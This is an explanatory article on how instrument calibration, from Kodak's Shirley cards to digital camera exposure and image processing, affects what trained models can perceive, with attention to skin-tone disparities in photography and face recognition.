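# How calibration defaults in cameras and sensors shape what trained models can perceive

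## From the world to the training file: what calibration does

Machine-learning models that work with pictures, sounds or medical readings learn from files recorded by instruments. A camera converts light into numbers, a microphone converts air pressure, and a fingertip sensor converts light that has passed through living tissue. Before these instruments go on sale, engineers adjust them until their numbers agree with a trusted reference, such as a grey card, a laboratory measurement or readings from a group of volunteers. This process sets the calibration defaults, which are the settings and conversion curves that an instrument uses unless someone changes them. The defaults are part of the instrumentation layer, all the hardware, firmware and processing between the world and the stored file. Any difference lost in this layer is missing from the data before training starts.

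### What calibration means

The International Vocabulary of Metrology, the standard dictionary of measurement science (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012), defines calibration as two steps. The first is to compare an instrument's readings with values from measurement standards, tracking the uncertainty in both. The second is to use that comparison to turn later readings into results. If a kitchen scale shows 1,010 grams under a 1,000-gram weight, the owner has learned the scale's error but has not changed the scale. Changing it to show 1,000 is a separate operation called adjustment, and JCGM's *[VIM3] 3.11 adjustment of a measuring system* warns against confusing the two. Adjustment requires a calibration beforehand and usually another afterwards. In everyday engineering speech, "calibration" covers both operations, as it does in the phrase "calibration default".

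A measurement standard is the trusted thing that an instrument is compared against. The examples in JCGM's *[VIM3] 5.1 measurement standard* include a one-kilogram mass with an uncertainty of 3 micrograms and a solution with a pH of 7.072. Metrologists use the term "reference standard" only for a standard that an organisation sets aside for calibrating its other standards, as in JCGM's *[VIM3] 5.6 reference measurement standard*. For cameras and medical sensors, it is more useful to apply the term loosely to the object, person, group or more exact measurement that somebody uses to adjust or check an instrument. A panel of volunteers can be a reference standard in this sense, but it differs from a one-kilogram mass because another panel might have given a different answer.

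Metrologists define measurement error as the measured value minus a reference value (JCGM), so the choice of reference matters. An instrument can therefore have a good calibration record, with almost no error on the people its makers tested, and still have considerable error on other people.

Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" for a property of a model's probabilities. A weather model is calibrated in this sense if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which the model forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain. This has no direct connection with adjusting a rain gauge. If researchers count rainy days with a gauge that misses light drizzle, the model's probabilities can match the record and still understate how often it rains.

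### One signal, from light to file

The European Machine Vision Association's standard for describing camera sensors (EMVA, 2021) models a single pixel as a chain of conversions. Photons hit the pixel during the exposure, and a fraction of them, called the quantum efficiency, release electrons. The camera's circuits convert the charge into a voltage, amplify it, and turn it into a whole number. A few electrons are present even in the dark, which adds a small constant to the signal. Up to this point the relation is linear, so doubling the light doubles the signal, apart from that constant.

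Real sensors add noise and have a ceiling. With both included, the value that the sensor records is

r = round( clip( K(ηn + d) + ε ) )

and the file that a model later receives is

file = J( P( r ) ).

Here *n* is the number of photons, η the quantum efficiency, *d* the number of electrons present without light, *K* the gain (digital levels per electron) and ε random noise. "Clip" sets values above the top level to that level and values below zero to zero, and "round" picks the nearest whole number. *P* is the processing that turns raw values into a picture, and *J* is compression.

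This example of the first line uses invented but plausible values and leaves out noise: η is 0.5, *d* is 20 electrons, *K* is 0.1 and the top level is 1,023. Then 10,000 photons give 0.1 × (5,000 + 20) = 502, and 20,000 photons give 1,002. The arithmetic gives 1,502 for 30,000 photons and 2,002 for 40,000, but the sensor records 1,023 for both. Rounding has a similar but much smaller effect, since 10,004 photons give 502.2, which the sensor also records as 502.

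Noise matters most at the dark end of the range. The number of photons that arrive in a fixed time varies by chance. This variation, called shot noise, follows a Poisson distribution, and *Anti-Aliasing Snapshot HDR Imaging Using Non-Regular Sensing* (2026) describes it as usually the most damaging kind of noise, especially in low light and short exposures. The typical variation is the square root of the photon count, which is 100 for 10,000 photons (1 per cent) and 10 for 100 photons (10 per cent). Under the same lamp, a dark surface reflects fewer photons than a pale one, so its image is proportionally noisier even when the sensor works as designed. The usable range lies between the noise and the brightest level the sensor can record, and the exposure setting determines which part of a scene falls within it.

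The same formula fits other instruments if another physical quantity replaces the photons. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built two computer-controlled laboratory boxes, one with lights and one a wind tunnel with fans, in which users can change every sensor setting. Several of the sensors deliver a voltage between 0 and 5, and the computer maps the range from zero up to a chosen reference voltage onto the whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. With a reference of 5 volts, each step is worth about 5 millivolts. With 1.1 volts, each step is worth about 1 millivolt, so the sensor resolves finer differences, but everything above 1.1 volts is recorded as 1,023. At that setting, the sensor for the angle of a polarising filter returned the same reading at every angle. The microphone in the wind tunnel involves the same trade-off between resolution and range. Choosing such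 a setting well requires some expectation of what the instrument will measure, and a default fixes one expectation for every later user.

A camera does most of the processing *P* in its image signal processor (ISP), the chip and software that turn raw values into a finished picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) gives the conventional sequence. The ISP subtracts the dark level, fills in the missing colours at each pixel (on most sensors each pixel has a single red, green or blue filter), and reduces noise. White balance then scales the three colour channels so that neutral surfaces look neutral under the scene's light. A 3×3 table of numbers converts the sensor's own colours into standard ones. Tone mapping compresses the range of brightness to what a screen can show, and a final curve, gamma encoding, spaces the brightness levels to suit human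 vision.

Several of these steps involve a judgement about what a picture ought to look like. The white-balance gains may come from an automatic algorithm, a manual setting or the camera's metadata, according to *FreqAdapt* (2026). Most people who take photographs use the automatic algorithm. White balance can also clip values a second time. In the formulas of *BurstGP* (2026), the processor multiplies each channel by its gain and caps the result at 1. With a red gain of 1.8, red values of 0.6 and 0.9 become 1.08 and 1.62, and both end up as 1, although the sensor recorded them as different.

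The last step is *J*. The camera usually reduces the picture to 8 bits, or 256 levels per colour, and saves it as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail to save space. If the sensor recorded 1,024 levels, the reduction to 8 bits removes three quarters of them before compression.

### Three kinds of error

Some distortions can be reversed after recording. Suppose a camera stores the square root of the light, so that a brightness of 0.25 becomes 0.5. Anyone who knows this can square the stored value and recover 0.25. Metrologists would call this a systematic error, one that stays constant or varies predictably over repeated measurements, and JCGM notes that a correction can compensate for such an error once it is known. Much of an ISP's processing is reversible too. In the test pipeline of *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026), tone mapping and colour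 correction are invertible, but JPEG compression loses detail even at a high quality setting of 90, and it made the method perform worse. The same pipeline takes its white balance and colour table from acquisition metadata, the information many cameras write into the file about how a recording was made. If a website strips out the metadata, the curve is still reversible in principle, but someone has to guess it. Rounding after the curve also makes the recovery approximate.

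An offset that differs between groups is harder to correct. Suppose a thermometer is exact for group A but reads 0.4 degrees too low for group B, and a hospital sets its fever threshold at 38.0. Two patients, one from each group, both have a true temperature of 38.0, but the thermometer shows 38.0 and 37.6. If the groups are equally large, readings are 0.2 too low on average. Adding 0.2 to every reading corrects the average and changes the two patients' readings to 38.2 and 37.8, so the patient from group B still has no recorded fever. A proper correction requires the size of the offset in each group, along with each patient's group or, better, the physical property that causes the offset. A file that contains only temperatures doesn't include this information.

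Some differences are also lost. In the earlier example, 30,000 and 40,000 photons were both recorded as 1,023, so no calculation on that number alone can tell which it was. A model may still make a good guess from neighbouring pixels or from other pictures it has seen, but that guess relies on what is usual in those pictures, so it is a poor guide to anyone who is unusual in them.

Averaging many measurements of the same thing tends to cancel out random noise, which varies unpredictably. It does not remove measurement bias, an error that leans consistently in one direction, either for everyone or for one group. Collecting more data from the same instrument makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce the bias.

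### Inputs, labels and test data

A supervised model learns from pairs of an input, such as a photograph, and a label, the answer that the developers treat as correct. If a camera clips the highlights on a face, the model has less information to work with, but the label (a person's name, say) can still be right, so the model's errors will show up in testing. If a thermometer with a constant offset supplies the label, the model learns that offset as part of the correct answer, and a well-trained model will reproduce it.

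Developers hold back some of the pairs as test data, to see how well the model works on cases it was not trained on. These pairs often come from the same collection as the training data, and so from the same instruments. For example, a model might estimate temperature from other signs, with the faulty thermometer providing the answers in both training and testing. If a patient in group B has a true temperature of 38.0 and the thermometer reads 37.6, a model that reproduces the fault by outputting 37.6 gets a perfect score, while a model that outputs 38.0 gets an error of 0.4. Detecting the fault requires paired measurements, in which a better instrument measures the same people at nearly the same time.

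A shared instrument can hide faults in the inputs as well. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task. If a cancer clinic contributed most of the malignant moles in a collection, and its camera gives pictures a bluish cast, a model can score well by detecting blue. The score stays high as long as the test pictures come from the same two or three cameras, but falls once the model receives pictures from elsewhere. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it later receives.

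Gamella and colleagues produced such shifts deliberately. They trained a small neural network to estimate the position of a hatch in their wind tunnel from a curve of air pressure, then changed how many readings the barometer averages for each measurement. The tunnel and task stayed the same and the curves changed only minutely, but the network failed. In a related experiment, they predicted the reading of a light sensor with simple linear models. Models that also used variables with no causal influence on the reading did better on data like the training data, but worse when an intervention changed those variables. The model that used only the settings of the light source was the most stable. These experiments show that a change in a sensor setting can be enough to make a model fail, but they used small models in a laboratory box, so we can infer little from the size of the effect about large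 systems trained on millions of varied pictures.

Many current systems use an encoder, a trained network that turns an image or a sound into a list of numbers, which other models use instead of the original pixels or audio. When an encoder drops a difference between inputs or keeps a trace of the camera, that loss or trace carries over to every model that works only from its numbers.

### Measuring skin colour

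Several well-documented group offsets concern skin, because cameras and many medical sensors work with light, and melanin absorbs light. Finding such an offset requires measuring skin colour, but *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* (Weir, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed way to do so.

The most common skin tone scale is the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types, from I (always burns, never tans) to VI (never burns, tans deeply). Dermatologists designed it to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It originally covered only white patients, types V and VI came later, and it correlates poorly with instrument readings of colour. The Monk Skin Tone scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk created with Google, is a set of ten printed or on-screen shades that a person compares with the skin or a photograph. The shade people choose varies with the region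 they come from, which is one of several reasons to doubt how reliable such scales are.

The individual typology angle (ITA) replaces the human eye with an instrument. A colorimeter pressed lightly against the skin supplies its own light and measures the colour that comes back as lightness *L*, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and as a position *b* on an axis from blue to yellow. Then

ITA = arctan( (L − 50) / b ) × 180/π

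gives an angle in degrees, and higher means lighter. Skin with *L* = 70 and *b* = 15 has an ITA of about 53°; with *L* = 35 and the same *b* it has −45°. Dermatologists commonly call skin above 55° very light and skin below −30° dark. Researchers also compute ITA from ordinary photographs, which is risky, since the white balance and compression of the camera have already altered the colours. Weir and colleagues advise placing a colour card in the frame, but nobody can add one to a picture that already exists.

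Many studies have data only on patients' recorded race, which is a poor stand-in for skin colour because skin tone varies widely within every racial and ethnic group. Suppose an instrument reads 4 units too high on dark skin and correctly on medium skin, and half the people in a racial category have dark skin and half have medium skin. Averaging the error by race would give 2 units, although nobody in the group has that error. Race can also bring in differences in care and circumstances unrelated to optics, so Weir and colleagues suggest that researchers consider balancing their datasets by both race and skin colour.

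Even a good measure of skin tone can show a gap in performance without showing its cause. Weir and colleagues cite a test of three skin-disease classifiers that all scored lower on Fitzpatrick types V and VI than on types I and II (0.55 vs. 0.64, 0.50 vs. 0.61, and 0.57 vs. 0.72). Cameras may have contributed to the gap, but so may a shortage of dark skin in the training pictures, since models tend to be most accurate on the skin types they trained on. The two causes can't be separated from the scores alone.

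## Kodak's reference cards and the printing of skin tones

The best-known reference image in colour photography is a studio portrait of a white woman. From the 1950s Kodak, which then sold almost all the colour film in the United States, supplied photo labs with such portraits to help them adjust their printing machines. Lab workers called them Shirley cards. The film and the photographer determined much of how a photograph looked before a lab printed it, although writers on technology often blame the cards for decades of poor photographs of dark skin.

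### How a lab used the card

Colour film produces a negative, in which light and dark are reversed and each colour appears as its opposite. A printing machine shines light through the negative onto light-sensitive paper. Its operator can make the whole print lighter or darker by changing the amount of light, and can shift all the colours together by changing the balance of red, green and blue. Lamps age and batches of paper differ, so the same settings can give different prints in two labs.

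Until 1954 Kodak included printing in the price of its film. After the US government made it stop, the company built a smaller printer, the S5, for independent labs. In NPR's *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin-Tone Standard* (2014), the former Kodak manager Ray DeMoulin says the printer came with a kit containing a colour print and negatives of the same picture. The lab processed and printed a negative, compared the result with Kodak's print, and adjusted the printer until the two matched. It then printed its customers' film at those settings.

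Later kits also included an underexposed and an overexposed negative, usually two stops under and two stops over, where each stop halves or doubles the light. In Steve's thread *Kodak Film Calibration* on the photography forum Photrio, a lab worker named Michael explains that technicians matched the "normal" negative first, then adjusted the printer's slope, the setting that compensates for badly exposed film, until the other two also gave good prints.

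In Kodak's instructions for moving one printer to a new paper, the operator measures how much cyan, magenta and yellow a reference print and a test print each contain. In the worked example, the reference print reads 75, 80 and 73 and the test print 90, 87 and 73. Subtracting the test readings from the reference readings gives differences of −15, −7 and 0. Dividing each difference by 10 gives colour corrections of −1.5, −0.7 and 0, and dividing the sum of the differences, −22, by 50 gives a correction of −0.4 for overall darkness. These four corrections then apply to every customer's picture on that paper.

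A lab can match two prints from one negative no matter who is in the picture, so this procedure mainly copied Kodak's idea of a good print into each lab. The choice of face mattered more at Kodak, where staff decided what a good print was, and in labs where technicians corrected pictures by eye to resemble the card. A lab worker in another Photrio thread, *the forgotten china girls hidden at the beginning of old films*, remembers that the Japanese company Fuji had a card biased towards Asian skin tones, and that correcting colours by it made white people look too yellow. This is one person's memory, but it describes how the skin colour on a reference card can affect pictures of other people.

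Labs could also use a reference without a face. In *A Simplified Motion-Picture Laboratory Control Method for Improved Color Duplication*, Pytlak and Fleischer proposed a standard patch of film for cinema labs, with densities midway between the usual extremes. Kodak wanted the patch to look neutral grey on the finished film, with a visual density of 1.0, meaning it lets through a tenth of the light. Labs using a grey patch don't have to choose a face as the reference, but the patch can't change how the film responds to skin.

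### Who was on the cards

The first Shirley was Shirley Page, a studio model for Kodak's new products, and later models were also called Shirley. All the early models were white, and many of the cards carried the word "normal". Lorna Roth, a media scholar at Concordia University in Montreal, has done most of the research on the cards. In ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016), Roth argues that the label made white skin the norm for everyone's pictures.

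The word may have had a more technical origin, since Kodak also labelled its control negatives "Normal", "Under" and "Over" by exposure. Lab workers could easily have understood it both ways. Michael, for one, recalls that Kodak chose the original model because she had "normal" Caucasian skin.

An army photography course, *Standard Negative and Color Printing*, advises that a standard negative should be typical of most negatives to be printed. In the 1950s, Roth told NPR, most camera buyers were white, so a white model was a reasonable choice by that rule. The rule keeps the average error low, but the errors are largest for the people who least resemble the reference.

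Roth dates Kodak's first two cards with African, Asian and white women to 1996 and 1997, and notes that all three women were rather pale. The lab worker who remembered Fuji's card dates a similar Kodak print to 1995 and had seen a three-model card from the German manufacturer Agfa before that. The new cards spread slowly, probably because labs were used to the old ones, and digital photography was about to make them unnecessary. In 2014 a Hollywood lab told NPR that a Shirley from the 1980s still appeared in the Kodak software it used to set its machines back to neutral.

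### Range, colour response and printer settings

Roth's research began in 1995, when a dealer in industrial machines complained about a Kodak photo lab he had bought. Whatever settings he tried, dark skin came out muddy, ashen or nearly black. Prints like these can have at least three causes, and each needs a different remedy.

Film and paper can reproduce only a limited range of brightness. Suppose, with invented figures, that a white shirt reflects 80 per cent of the light, a pale face 40, a dark face 5 and the shadows on that face 2.5. If the paper shows detail only over a range of 16 to 1, a print that keeps detail in the shirt reaches down to 5 per cent, and the shadows that give the dark face its shape turn black. A lighter print that reaches down to 2.5 per cent keeps those shadows but turns everything above 40 per cent white, including the highlights on the pale face.

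A contributor to *White skin bias in old stock film*, also on Photrio, saw this happen in a picture of a violin class. Exposing for the fairest student left only the teeth of the darkest visible, and exposing for the darkest reduced the fairest to two dots for eyes. Another contributor replied that the negative had probably recorded both students and that the paper had lost the detail. If so, a patient printer could have recovered it by exposing parts of the print separately. Roth describes the same pattern in school photographs that Kodak took in Rochester, New York, in the 1950s. Dark-skinned children's features were lost in group pictures but showed much better in individual portraits, where the photographer could adjust for each child. A limited brightness range would produce this pattern regardless of whose face was on the reference card.

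Another possible cause is the film's colour response. Colour film has layers that respond to blue, green and red light, and chemists decide which wavelengths each layer records and which dye it forms. Henning (2024) writes in *Photography's Other Sensitivities* that photographic emulsions respond mostly to blue unless manufacturers add dyes that extend their sensitivity towards yellow and red. Henning also recounts the media historian Brian Winston's 1985 argument that Kodak's chemists of the 1930s wanted to make white skin look "more pleasing" than it does in nature. Winston took the idea of "pleasing flesh tones" from an industry text of 1939. This is good evidence of the industry's aims, but it doesn't show how far the film misrepresented darker skin. Henning accepts that the film had cultural biases, but points out that the materials also behaved in ways their makers struggled to control.

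A fault of this kind would show up as different colour errors on different skins in the same light. A former Kodak researcher who posts on Photrio as Photo Engineer reports that dark skin often looked distinctly purple on other companies' films. If pale skin looks right in the same print, adding green to remove the purple will make the pale skin greenish, so no single printer setting corrects both. American television had a related problem. Roth reports that the actress Whoopi Goldberg and the interviewer Barbara Walters needed such different camera settings that for a while broadcasters filmed each with a separate camera and merged the pictures. In the early 1990s a team at the Dutch electronics company Philips built a prototype camera with two stored skin-tone settings, one for darker and one for lighter skin.

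The printer settings are the cause most directly connected with the card. *Shirley Cards*, a radio documentary by 99% Invisible, explains that an accurate print of a dark-skinned person might need different settings, and that most one-hour labs, which sold speed and low prices, didn't change them. This error is the easiest to reverse, because anyone who still has the negative can reprint it with different settings.

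Some bad pictures resulted from how the photographer set the exposure, not from Kodak's calibration. The photographer Ibarionex Perello, who attended a Catholic school in Los Angeles in the 1970s, thinks the school photographer took one light reading and used it for every child.

### Why Kodak changed its film

*Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm* (Roth, 2009) argues that the emulsions of colour film, its light-sensitive coatings, were biased toward light skin. The main evidence is interviews with staff at Kodak and at television networks in several countries. Many of them told Roth that film design followed from science and had nothing to do with race. In the late 1990s, after long resistance, some key people in the industry acknowledged that cultural choices had played a part.

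Kodak executives told Roth that two large customers had prompted the change in the mid-1960s and 1970s. A chocolate company couldn't tell milk chocolate from dark in its advertisements, and furniture makers couldn't tell one wood from another. Parents had complained earlier about school photographs, but Ramirez (2020) writes in *How 20th Century Camera Film Captured a Snapshot of American Bias* that Kodak dismissed those complaints. Earl Kage, a former manager of Kodak's research studios, told Roth that, as far as he knew, "it was never Black flesh that was addressed as a serious problem."

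Two of the improved films had other selling points. Roth dates Vericolor III to the early 1980s and says that Kodak designed it for weddings, where a white gown and a black tuxedo often appear in the same picture. She dates Gold Max, a consumer film, to the 1990s. Kodak promoted it as able to photograph a dark horse in low light, which Roth suspects was a coded way to advertise better pictures of dark skin.

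If the executives remembered correctly, Kodak could improve how its film reproduced browns once a customer with enough money asked. That supports Roth's argument, which Priceonomics quotes, that chemists could have designed film for a wider range of skin tones from the start. But the interviews took place decades after the events, and memories of a company's motives are weaker evidence than its test records would be.

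Former Kodak engineers remember more attention to dark skin. Photo Engineer writes that in the 1960s and 1970s the research staff took test pictures with up to three skin types together, so that one printer setting would suit them all. In Brown's thread *Kodak's Shirley*, he says the women they chose were a freckled redhead, a brunette from central Europe and an African American, and that the tests also included Asian subjects. He also recalls that his African American technician pointed out a problem that the team was already working to eliminate. Bob Shanebrook, who writes about how Kodak made film, says in the same thread that the Shirley negatives were one simple example among several types of scene used to measure film. Jim Lyon, who joined Kodak in the 1970s, told NPR that he began using Black models heavily in tests because he wanted a film that reproduced everybody's skin properly.

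Much of this is compatible with Roth's account. Kodak could photograph several skin types in its own studios and still send labs a card with one white woman on it, and tests in the 1960s came too late to affect the film used for school photographs in the 1950s. The main disagreement is about whether anyone at Kodak treated the rendering of dark skin as a serious problem. Kage and Photo Engineer may have worked in different departments or remember different years. Photo Engineer posted one of the test pictures with the faces obscured, and a reader objected that all three women seemed to have nearly the same skin tone. Photo Engineer replied that the original showed clear differences, but conceded that it wasn't the best example.

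The artists Adam Broomberg and Oliver Chanarin came closest to a practical test when they tried out old Kodak film. Chanarin told Ramirez that it "wasn't calibrated to deal with that kind of range of exposure", which suggests a problem with brightness range more than colour response. The test is also weak evidence about the film as Kodak sold it, since Cho, in *Darkroom Material*, describes the stock they took to Gabon as dead and says it yielded only one successful picture.

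Cho also discusses two political disputes that often come up alongside the Shirley cards. The director Jean-Luc Godard refused to use Kodak film in Mozambique in 1977 (NPR gives 1978) and called it racist, a professional judgement unsupported by measurements. The other dispute concerned Polaroid's ID-2, a camera that compensated for dark skin with an extra burst of light rather than new film chemistry. South Africa's apartheid government used it to make photographs for the passbooks that restricted Black South Africans' movements, so they had good reason not to want the improvement. Polaroid's workers protested, and the company left the country in 1977.

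### From old prints to training data

Scanned photographs could bring any of these effects into a training set. A scan of a print reflects the photographer's exposure, the film's colour response, the printer settings and the limits of the paper. A scan of the negative avoids the effects of the printer and paper, so it may keep shadow detail that the print lost, but the scanning software applies its own conversion. To correct for these effects, a model developer would need to know the film stock and whether the scan came from a print or a negative, and the image file may not record either.

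Roth, Winston and the Kodak engineers dealt with film and prints. None of them tested a trained model, so their evidence does not demonstrate an effect on one, but it does explain how a reference becomes a norm. Kodak chose sitters who resembled most of its customers, labs around the world matched their machines to those portraits, and a print counted as correct if the woman on the card looked right.

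To test whether an old film stock affects a model's accuracy, researchers could photograph the same people on that film and with a digital camera whose colour response is known, include a colour chart in every frame, and compare the model's accuracy on the two sets. They would need film in good condition, which is hard to find decades after production ended. Without such pairs, low accuracy on old photographs of dark-skinned people could come from faded dyes or careless exposure as easily as from the film's design.

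## Automatic exposure and colour processing in digital cameras

Labs that used Kodak's Shirley cards adjusted a printer once and ran many customers' films through it. A digital camera makes similar choices anew for each picture. It sets the exposure, and its image signal processor (ISP) turns the sensor's raw values into a finished file within milliseconds. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes these steps and notes that two manufacturers can tune the same ISP hardware to produce different-looking pictures. The tuning affects how much facial detail reaches the file, and so what a model can learn from it.

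### Two faces against a pale wall

A camera sets exposure before any processing. It can collect more light with a wider aperture or a longer exposure time, or amplify the signal through the ISO setting. Most phones have a fixed aperture, so they can adjust only exposure time and amplification. Automatic methods often set exposure using the scene's average brightness and the difference in brightness between its lightest and darkest parts.

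The simplest automatic exposure rule aims for an average brightness of mid-grey, by convention the tone of a surface that reflects 18 per cent of the light falling on it. This works if the light and dark areas of a scene roughly balance. If a white wall fills most of the frame, the camera darkens the wall to grey, along with anyone in front of it.

Suppose that two people stand in the same light before a wall that reflects 60 per cent and fills most of the frame. One has skin that reflects 35 per cent and the other 8 per cent (invented figures). The camera brings the wall from 0.60 down to 0.18 by multiplying everything by 0.3, so the faces land at 0.105 and 0.024 on a scale where 1 is the brightest value the sensor can record. The standard sRGB curve then converts each linear value *L* into an 8-bit level:

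level = 255 × (1.055 × L^(1/2.4) − 0.055)

This gives about 91 for the lighter face and 43 for the darker one. (Very dark values, below about 0.003, follow a straight line.) Shading shows the shape of the nose and cheekbones. If it makes parts of each face 20 per cent brighter or darker than that face's average, the shading spans about 18 levels on the lighter face and 10 on the darker one.

Photon noise widens the gap. If a pixel holds 10,000 electrons at full brightness, it collects 1,050 from the lighter face and 240 from the darker. The noise is the square root of the count, which is 3.1 per cent of the signal for the lighter face and 6.5 per cent for the darker. After the sRGB curve, the noise is about 1.5 levels on both faces, but the darker face has roughly half the shading.

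The result depends heavily on what the camera meters:

| Metered surface | Lighter face: average level | Lighter face: levels of shading | Darker face: average level | Darker face: levels of shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale wall (0.60) | 91 | 18 | 43 | 10 |
| Grey card (0.18) | 160 | 29 | 80 | 16 |
| Darker face (0.08) | 230 | 41 | 118 | 22 |

Metering on the darker face instead of the wall multiplies the exposure by 7.5. If the camera does this with a longer exposure time, the pixel collects 1,800 electrons from that face and the noise falls to 2.4 per cent. If it only amplifies the signal, the pixel still collects 240 electrons and the noise stays at 6.5 per cent. In both cases the wall clips to pure white, as does any highlight on the lighter face more than 27 per cent brighter than the rest of that face.

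The camera could also photograph the two people separately and meter each face to 0.18. Each face would then have 22 levels of shading and an average level of 118. This helps in telling people apart, but it removes the difference in skin tone, so neither picture would be a faithful portrait.

A dark background causes the opposite fault. If the wall reflects only 5 per cent of the light, the camera multiplies everything by 3.6, which clips the lighter face and leaves the darker one well exposed at 0.29. Imatest's *Equity in Camera Technologies* shows the more familiar fault in a real device. The company, which makes camera test charts, photographed two mannequins under the same lights with a $50 webcam at its default settings, and the one with darker skin came out under-exposed. A test of one webcam and two mannequins can't show how common the fault is.

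Current phones often do better than this single-exposure example. HDR+, which Google introduced on its Nexus and Pixel phones, merges two to eight frames, under-exposing each to protect the highlights. Averaging four aligned frames of a still scene halves the noise, which would reduce noise in the darker face from 6.5 per cent to about 3.2.

### From raw values to a JPEG

The ISP begins by subtracting the black level, the sensor's reading in the dark. The right amount often varies with the camera's settings. If the ISP subtracts 0.004 too much from every pixel, the lighter face in front of the pale wall loses about 4 per cent of its signal and the darker one 17 per cent. At this stage the ISP also fills in defective pixels and brightens the corners of the frame, where the lens delivers less light. These corrections use maps that the manufacturer measured in the factory, so they rely on the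 sensor and lens still behaving as they did there.

Demosaicking estimates the missing two thirds of a picture's colour values from neighbouring pixels. The usual methods assume that colour changes smoothly except at edges, and may produce errors in fine patterns such as woven cloth.

White balance requires an estimate of the colour of the light. One old method, "grey world", assumes that the colours in a scene average out to neutral. If a face fills the frame and its raw red, green and blue values average 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, this method brings all three averages to 0.4 and turns the face grey. Modern algorithms use better estimates, but they still have to distinguish brown objects from warm light.

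Afifi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing*, write white balance and the conversion to standard colours together as

standard colour = M × (D × raw colour)

where *D* holds the white-balance gains and *M* is a 3×3 matrix. The ISP interpolates *M* between matrices that the manufacturer calibrated for that camera under known lights. The sensor's filters don't match the responses of the human eye, so no matrix can get every surface right. A manufacturer has to choose one that works well for a set of reference colours, and the errors may be larger for colours unlike those.

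The ISP then adjusts colours to make them more pleasing. Delbracio and colleagues report that groups of experts, known as "golden eyes", often tune the tables for this step by hand, and that some cameras treat skin tones separately. Manufacturers may also sell the same camera model with different settings in different regions. Versions for Asia and South America often have a slightly more vivid look than those for Europe and North America, so even the camera model in a file's metadata may not identify the processing.

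The tone curve redistributes brightness. Afifi and colleagues use the formula

f(x) = x^a / (x^a + (c(1 − x))^b)

The curve changes nothing when *a*, *b* and *c* all equal 1. Raising *a* and *b* to 1.5 increases contrast in the middle of the range, which many viewers like. In the pale-wall example, this barely affects the lighter face, which keeps about 19 levels of shading, but reduces the darker face from 10 levels to 7. Setting *c* to 0.5 instead, with *a* and *b* at 1, brightens the shadows and gives the darker face about 12 levels.

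Denoising smooths out small variations on the assumption that they are noise. A fine line that reflects 5 per cent less light than the skin around it would differ from that skin by 2.2 levels on the lighter face, which is more than the noise, and by 1.2 levels on the darker face, which is less. A filter that removes everything smaller than the noise would erase the line only from the darker face. Sharpening exaggerates small differences, including any remaining noise. JPEG compression then discards the fine detail that people are least likely to notice, which suits human viewers but not necessarily models.

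These choices together produce large differences between devices. *Region-Specific Calibration Achieves Excellent Inter-Device Reliability for Smartphone Dermatology* (2025) compares photographs of the same 965 Korean people taken with a professional-style camera, a phone and a tablet. Average facial lightness, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 64.9 on the camera, 60.6 on the phone and 53.2 on the tablet, and the phone and tablet recorded about half as much yellow as the camera. The individual typology angle calculated from these averages is roughly 27° for the camera, 36° for the phone and 12° for the tablet.

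People judging skin tone in photographs are less affected by the camera than pixel measurements are. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024), the measured lightness of faces differed by 23 units between two devices, but the skin tones that viewers chose differed by the equivalent of only 5 or 6. The viewers apparently corrected for exposure, though their ratings also had a strong racial bias. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) concludes that photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions are unsuitable for measuring skin tone.

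### Evidence from face recognition

A face recognition system first has to find a face in the picture. A matcher then computes how similar that face is to a stored picture, and the system declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. A false non-match is a failure to match two pictures of the same person, and a false match is a match between pictures of two different people.

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a continuing test of face recognition algorithms by the US standards institute, false non-matches depend strongly on image quality. Under-exposing dark skin or over-exposing fair skin raises them. False matches can differ between groups even in excellent pictures, for example when the training set contained too few people from one group. According to a summary of NIST's 2019 results reposted by Explore AI Ethics (2019), false non-match rates in lower-quality border-crossing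 photographs were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Mugshots from a setup designed to work well for all races gave different results, and NIST attributed the difference to image quality. The two collections also contain different people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the camera's effect.

The US Department of Homeland Security came closer to isolating it by keeping the matcher fixed. *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) tested eleven commercial face-photography systems on 363 volunteers in a controlled environment. One leading commercial algorithm then compared all the pictures with stored ones. The researchers estimated each person's skin reflectance from separate enrolment photographs and used linear models to distinguish its effect from those of age, gender, height and glasses.

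Darker skin was associated with slower transactions and lower similarity scores, and skin reflectance predicted both better than the volunteers' self-reported race. The effect on scores varied between systems and almost disappeared in the most accurate one. All eleven systems used the same matcher, so the variation must come from how they acquired the pictures. Acquisition includes lighting, camera position and the software that picks a frame, so the test can't isolate the effect of the sensor or its ISP. The matcher may also perform worse on poor pictures of dark skin than on poor pictures of light skin, and using the same matcher for every system doesn't rule that out.

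The same team later analysed 148 combinations of camera and algorithm, using tests with 422 volunteers in 2019 and 560 in 2020. For each combination, it modelled scores from the volunteers' personal characteristics, dropping any that did not improve the prediction. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) report that facial lightness remained in 61 per cent of the models and race in only 6 per cent, always alongside lightness. This suggests that optics matter, but lightness is also a finer measure than a racial category, so it could predict scores better whatever the mechanism. The gap in actual identifications was smaller than some of these results might suggest. In the department's 2021 test, the median system identified 97 per cent of people with lighter skin and 93 per cent of those with darker skin, while the best systems exceeded 98 per cent in every group, according to Biometric Update's *Research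 indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy*.

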